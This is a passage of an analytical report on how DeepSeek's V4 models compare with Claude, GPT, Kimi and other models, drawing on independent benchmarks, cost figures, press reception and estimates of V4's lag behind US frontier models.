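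The April test also showed how much V4 relies on long reasoning. V4-Pro generated 190 million tokens on the Intelligence Index and V4-Flash generated 240 million, among the highest totals of any models Artificial Analysis had tested. At launch prices, output tokens accounted for about $660 of V4-Pro's $1,071 bill. Claude Opus 4.7 cost more than four times as much, at $4,811, but Kimi K2.6 cost $948 and scored higher, and V3.2 had cost $71. DeepSeek's later price cut would have reduced V4-Pro's bill to roughly $270 if it applied equally to every kind of token.

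### Long programming tasks

The preview's worst independent coding result came from DeepSWE, a Datacurve benchmark of 113 tasks based on 91 open-source repositories in five programming languages. According to Epoch AI, the tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were never added to the public projects, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. A hand-written program for each task checks how the finished software behaves, so a model can solve the problem in its own way.

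The tasks are also larger than those in older tests. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, a newsletter article, notes that the prompts are brief, but the solutions need about 5.5 times as many lines of code as those in SWE-bench Pro. One task is to add a feature to a small programming language so that programmers can specify a step size when selecting part of an array or string, as in `value[start:end:step]`. The model has to find the relevant code itself and make every part of the language handle the new form.

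Every model runs in the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, and attempts the full set four times. Datacurve's leaderboard had these results before DeepSeek released the official versions:

| Model | Tasks solved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70% | $6.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58% | $12.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56% | $4.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54% | $18.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | $5.52 |
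| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | $5.39 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 24% | $3.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | $1.84 |
| V4-Pro preview | 8% | $4.22 |

V4-Pro solved less than a third as many tasks as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released four weeks after the January report. The margin of error is about three points, so chance doesn't explain the gap. DeepSeek's own figure for the preview, 12.8%, is somewhat higher, perhaps because of the harness, but it would barely change V4-Pro's place.

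V4's result is less strange because Gemini 3.1 Pro has the same weakness. In DeepSeek's April table, both models scored 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, level with Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also close to Opus 4.6 on Epoch AI's general index. Evidently, a model can be strong in general and good at short repairs to well-known Python projects, yet fail at most long, unfamiliar tasks.

V4's low price did not help much here either. At $4.22 per attempt and an 8% success rate, V4-Pro cost about $53 per solved task, compared with about $8 for GPT-5.4. Even with 75% off the whole bill, it would cost about $13.

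DeepSWE shows that the released V4 was far behind the Claude and GPT models on sale in April. Its leaderboard includes neither Opus 4.5 nor GPT-5.2, so it doesn't show how V4 would have done against the models on sale in January, when the claim was made.

*Code-QA-Bench* (May 2026) reports a better result for V4, but it is unclear which model was tested. The paper tests whether models can answer questions about a repository. When the researchers removed the documentation, so that models had to work out the answers from the code, V4-Pro scored 0.892 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.891, even though Opus 4.6 had written the questions. The paper identifies the DeepSeek model as "deepseek-v4-0324", with a context window of 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek released no V4 with that name or window, and 0324 was the label of a March 2025 update to V3. Until the researchers clear this up, the result should not count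 for or against V4.

### User votes and developers' trials

Arena, a website for comparing models, rates them by users' votes instead of checking their output against fixed answers, as benchmarks do. A user requests a web page or small application, receives two versions without knowing which models made them, and votes for the one they prefer. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that the official V4-Flash was seventh overall on the web-development leaderboard, with a rating of 1,577.

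V4-Flash's position on this leaderboard is strong for a small, cheap model, and it shows that people liked the web pages it made. But voters mostly judge what they can see and click on, so they are unlikely to notice security holes or code that is hard to change. V4-Flash did not lead the leaderboard, and even a lead would support "better at coding" only for short web projects.

Trials by developers are closer to real work but usually much smaller. Kilo Code gave four models the same specification for a program called FlowGraph and scored the results with one rubric. Kilo's *We Tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash Against Claude Opus 4.7* gave Opus 4.7 91 points out of 100, the V4-Pro preview 77 and Kimi K2.6 68. V4-Pro's attempt cost $2.25. V4-Flash received 60 points for a program that cost two cents but failed to build. The test covered one project and no GPT models, and a second attempt could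 have changed the order. V4-Pro's nine-point lead over Kimi K2.6 deserves little weight, because Kimi K2.6 did three times as well as V4-Pro on DeepSWE.

*AgentLens* (2026), a paper from July, evaluated whole sessions instead of only the finished code. Using 32 records of agents working on Java tasks, it scored V4-Flash at 64.8, V4-Pro at 64.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 76.2. The V4 models ran in Explyt AI Agent, a harness that the researchers built, while that Opus score came from Claude Code, so some of the gap may come from the harness. The researchers suspect that a smaller Claude model did better in Claude Code because it was familiar with that tool. They call the leaderboard the least interesting product of their benchmark, and 32 records are too few to separate the two V4 models.

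The official V4-Pro did well in a trial by the blogger AkitaOnRails, but so did nearly everyone else. AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks* (2026) lists these results from August:

| Model | Score | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93 | $21.82 | 53 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93 | About $45 | 57 minutes |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92 | $1.50 | 43 minutes |
| V4-Pro-0813 | 91 | $5.01 | 82 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91 | $44.28 | 44 minutes |
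| Kimi K2.6 | 91 | $2.64 | 34 minutes |

Kimi K2.5, from January, beat Opus 4.7 in this test at about a thirtieth of the cost. The task was probably too easy to rank strong models, so V4-Pro's two-point deficit means very little. For a job of this difficulty, a programmer could save money by using V4-Pro instead of Claude or GPT, and save more by using an older Kimi. V4-Pro also took the longest of the six models.

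SemiAnalysis reviewers tried GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and V4 for *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos, Kruse and four co-authors, 2026), published on the day of the preview. They judged GPT-5.5 materially better than every other model at some tasks. They based this view on using the models rather than a single score, and it matches GPT-5.5's large lead on DeepSWE.

### A quiet reception

V4 caused far less alarm than R1. Thorbecke wrote in *DeepSeek's V4 Model Shows Widening Gap with US Frontier AI* that it landed "not with a bang but a whimper", and world markets barely reacted. Thorbecke based the claim that the gap was widening on CAISI's results, but the reaction had been muted from the start, a week before CAISI published them.

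The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* also rated V4 below the leading models, describing it as "not competitive with frontier U.S. models", and found no evidence that Chinese companies were catching up. It said V4 was probably the best open-source option available, but on the two indices above, the April preview of V4-Pro was close to the top of the open models and did not lead them. V4-Pro did lead the open models on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' test of practical office work, with a rating of 1554 against 1535 for GLM-5.1 and 1484 for Kimi K2.6.

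The article also reports that DeepSeek's technical paper put V4's reasoning and agentic abilities level with those of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5. If DeepSeek's engineers thought the April model only matched January's best, that casts doubt on the employees' claim that it was already ahead. But the paper claimed a lead over GPT-5.2 on reasoning tests, so the article's description may slightly understate V4's results.

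The case for V4 rested more on price and openness than on top performance. For routine work, a model that is slightly worse and several times cheaper may be the sensible choice. This argument became stronger in July. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) described the official V4-Flash as a powerful coding model that cost pennies to use, and as a sign that AI was becoming a commodity. Willison (2026), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, thought it might offer the most intelligence for the money of any available model.

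### The official V4-Flash

The official Flash was a much bigger surprise than the preview. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it on 31 July with the revised Intelligence Index:

| Model | Intelligence Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51 |
| V4-Flash-0731 | 50 |
| V4-Pro preview | 44 |
| V4-Flash preview | 40 |

V4-Flash gained ten points in 14 weeks and passed a model more than five times its size. It improved on every test in the index. Its GDPval-AA rating rose from 1189 to 1559, and its score on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, rose five points to 50%. It also used 12% fewer output tokens.

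The official version of V4-Flash answered 37% of the questions correctly on a factual test, the same as the preview. When it did not know an answer, it made one up 84% of the time, down from 96% for the preview. One would expect this pattern from better post-training of an unchanged base model, which would change the model's behaviour but not the facts it had learned.

GPT-5.6 Luna, one point ahead, was one of OpenAI's cheaper models, and OpenAI cut its price by 80% the same day. V4-Flash still cost about 60% less per task on DeepSeek's service. A major reason is that DeepSeek discounts repeated input by 98%, while most companies discount it by 90%. For agent work, this discount can matter more than the listed price.

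### The official V4-Pro

Independent results for the official V4-Pro are harder to interpret. Vals AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* (2026) gives it 52.4% on the Vals Index, which covers several kinds of professional work, up from 42.9% for the preview. The official version ranked 18th. Vals AI has changed this index too. In April, it ranked the preview ninth of 45, with 63.9%, on an earlier version.

In that evaluation's coding tests, V4-Pro scored 96.4% on SWE-bench Verified, second to Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, however, it scored 54.7%, ranking 33rd of 52 models, and only 29% on the hard tasks.

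V4-Pro's low reported cost is a reason to distrust its high score. Vals AI puts the average at two cents per problem, compared with $1.29 for Opus 5. At the listed price of $3.96 per million output tokens, two cents buys about 5,000 tokens, with nothing left for reading the repository. Unless the cost figure is wrong, V4-Pro fixed nearly every problem with very little work. It may have become highly efficient, or the problems, which have been public for years, may have been in its training data. Either way, the benchmark had become too easy to separate the leading models, since Kimi K3 scored 93.4%.

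The low score also needs explaining, because it is 33 points below DeepSeek's, and comparing the testers helps. The table includes the preview and official Flash scores that NVIDIA reproduces from DeepSeek. Artificial Analysis' score for the Flash preview follows from the 17-point gain it reported. Vals AI's score for V4-Flash comes from its evaluation of the successor, which gives both the new score and the improvement (Vals AI, 2026).

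| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSeek | Artificial Analysis | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash preview | 61.8% | About 62% | No score |
| V4-Flash-0731 | 82.7% | 79% | About 67% |
| V4-Pro-0813 | 87.9% | No score | 54.7% |

Artificial Analysis got scores close to DeepSeek's for both versions of Flash, which is good evidence that the summer improvement was real and not inflated. Vals AI got lower scores for both official models and put Pro below Flash, the reverse of DeepSeek's order. Its set-up seems to suit V4 poorly, especially Pro. Pro's slowness may be one cause, since it averaged 58 minutes per test on the Vals Index and an agent that runs out of time fails the task. DeepSeek also used its own harness, so a buyer who runs V4-Pro in another one may not get 87.9%.

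The two official models scored about the same on the Vals Index. V4-Pro scored 52.4% and V4-Flash-0731 about 53.6%, a figure inferred from its successor's score of 57.9% and gain of 4.3 points. V4-Pro did better on Vibe Code Bench, which tests building whole applications, scoring 82% to V4-Flash's roughly 75%.

News reports, including it-daily's *New AI Model* (2026), gave V4-Pro-0813 a score of 53 on Artificial Analysis' index. The it-daily article described the model as weak on benchmarks but impressive at finding security flaws. Artificial Analysis' own page for the model now shows 23, because it has since rebuilt the index around nine evaluations, including newer and harder tests. A score of 53 would fit the scale used in August, when V4-Flash had 50 and Kimi K3 had 57, but press reports remain the source for that figure.

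Surge AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models, found that the official V4-Pro was clearly better than the Pro preview at office and professional work. V4-Pro scored 59.7 on its Tuesday Work Index, compared with 49.1 for the preview, 66.8 for Claude Fable 5 and 66.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of following complicated professional instructions, V4-Pro reached 83% of the top score for less than a tenth of the cost.

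Neither official model outperformed the best Claude and GPT models on sale that summer in any of these tests. V4-Pro trailed both on Surge AI's index and trailed Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified, the test with V4-Pro's best result.

The official versions probably did better against January's models, although the evidence is indirect. The V4-Pro preview matched Opus 4.5 on Epoch AI's index, and V4-Flash-0731 beat that preview by six points on Artificial Analysis' index. The comparison with GPT-5.2 is closer. V4-Flash-0731 finished one point behind GLM-5.2, which Epoch AI scores at 152.7, one point below GPT-5.2. That makes the official Flash about equal to GPT-5.2 overall, and the official Pro about equal or slightly better if the reported 53 is right. No independent tester has published a coding comparison of either official model with Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2.

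### How many months behind

Estimates of V4's lag in April range from three months to more than eight:

| Basis | Lag | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's technical report | 3 to 6 months | Reasoning |
| Council on Foreign Relations | About 7 months | The US lead over China |
| Epoch AI's scores, from the points gap | About 7.6 months | V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 |
| CAISI | About 8 months | Five domains |
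| Epoch AI's scores, from release dates | About 8.5 months | V4-Pro and GPT-5 |

The two Epoch AI rows are calculated from its data. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. V4-Pro scored 8.9 points below GPT-5.5, which equals 7.6 months at that rate. The other calculation uses the release date of the first US model to do as well as V4-Pro. That was GPT-5, which had almost the same score and came out eight and a half months earlier.

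CAISI's estimate therefore doesn't look like an outlier, even though CAISI used different tests. DeepSeek's estimate is shorter mainly because it covers only reasoning and leaves out GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released one day before the preview. If DeepSeek had released V4 two days earlier, Opus 4.7 would have had the highest score among the standard Claude and GPT models, and the gap on Epoch AI's index would have been 5.6 months, which is within DeepSeek's range.

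The lag is an imprecise measure because it can change by two months overnight, and the uncertainty in V4-Pro's own score is larger than that. At 14 points a year, the score's confidence interval spans about eight and a half months of progress. The errors in different models' scores are probably correlated to some extent, so the lag is known more precisely than this interval implies, but not precisely enough to distinguish seven months from eight.

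It is equally hard to tell whether DeepSeek was falling further behind. When V3.2 came out in December, it was 6.8 points below Gemini 3 Pro, a lag of 5.8 months at the same rate, compared with 7.6 months for V4. The increase fits Thorbecke's description of a widening gap, but it depends heavily on GPT-5.5's timing. If V4-Flash-0731 did match GPT-5.2, it did so 7.6 months after OpenAI released that model, so the summer's improvement only kept the lag from growing.

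The lag on long programming tasks cannot be estimated in months. The preview scored 8% on DeepSWE, below every Claude and GPT model in the table, and Datacurve's results include no 2025 models from Anthropic or OpenAI that could show when those companies were at the same level.
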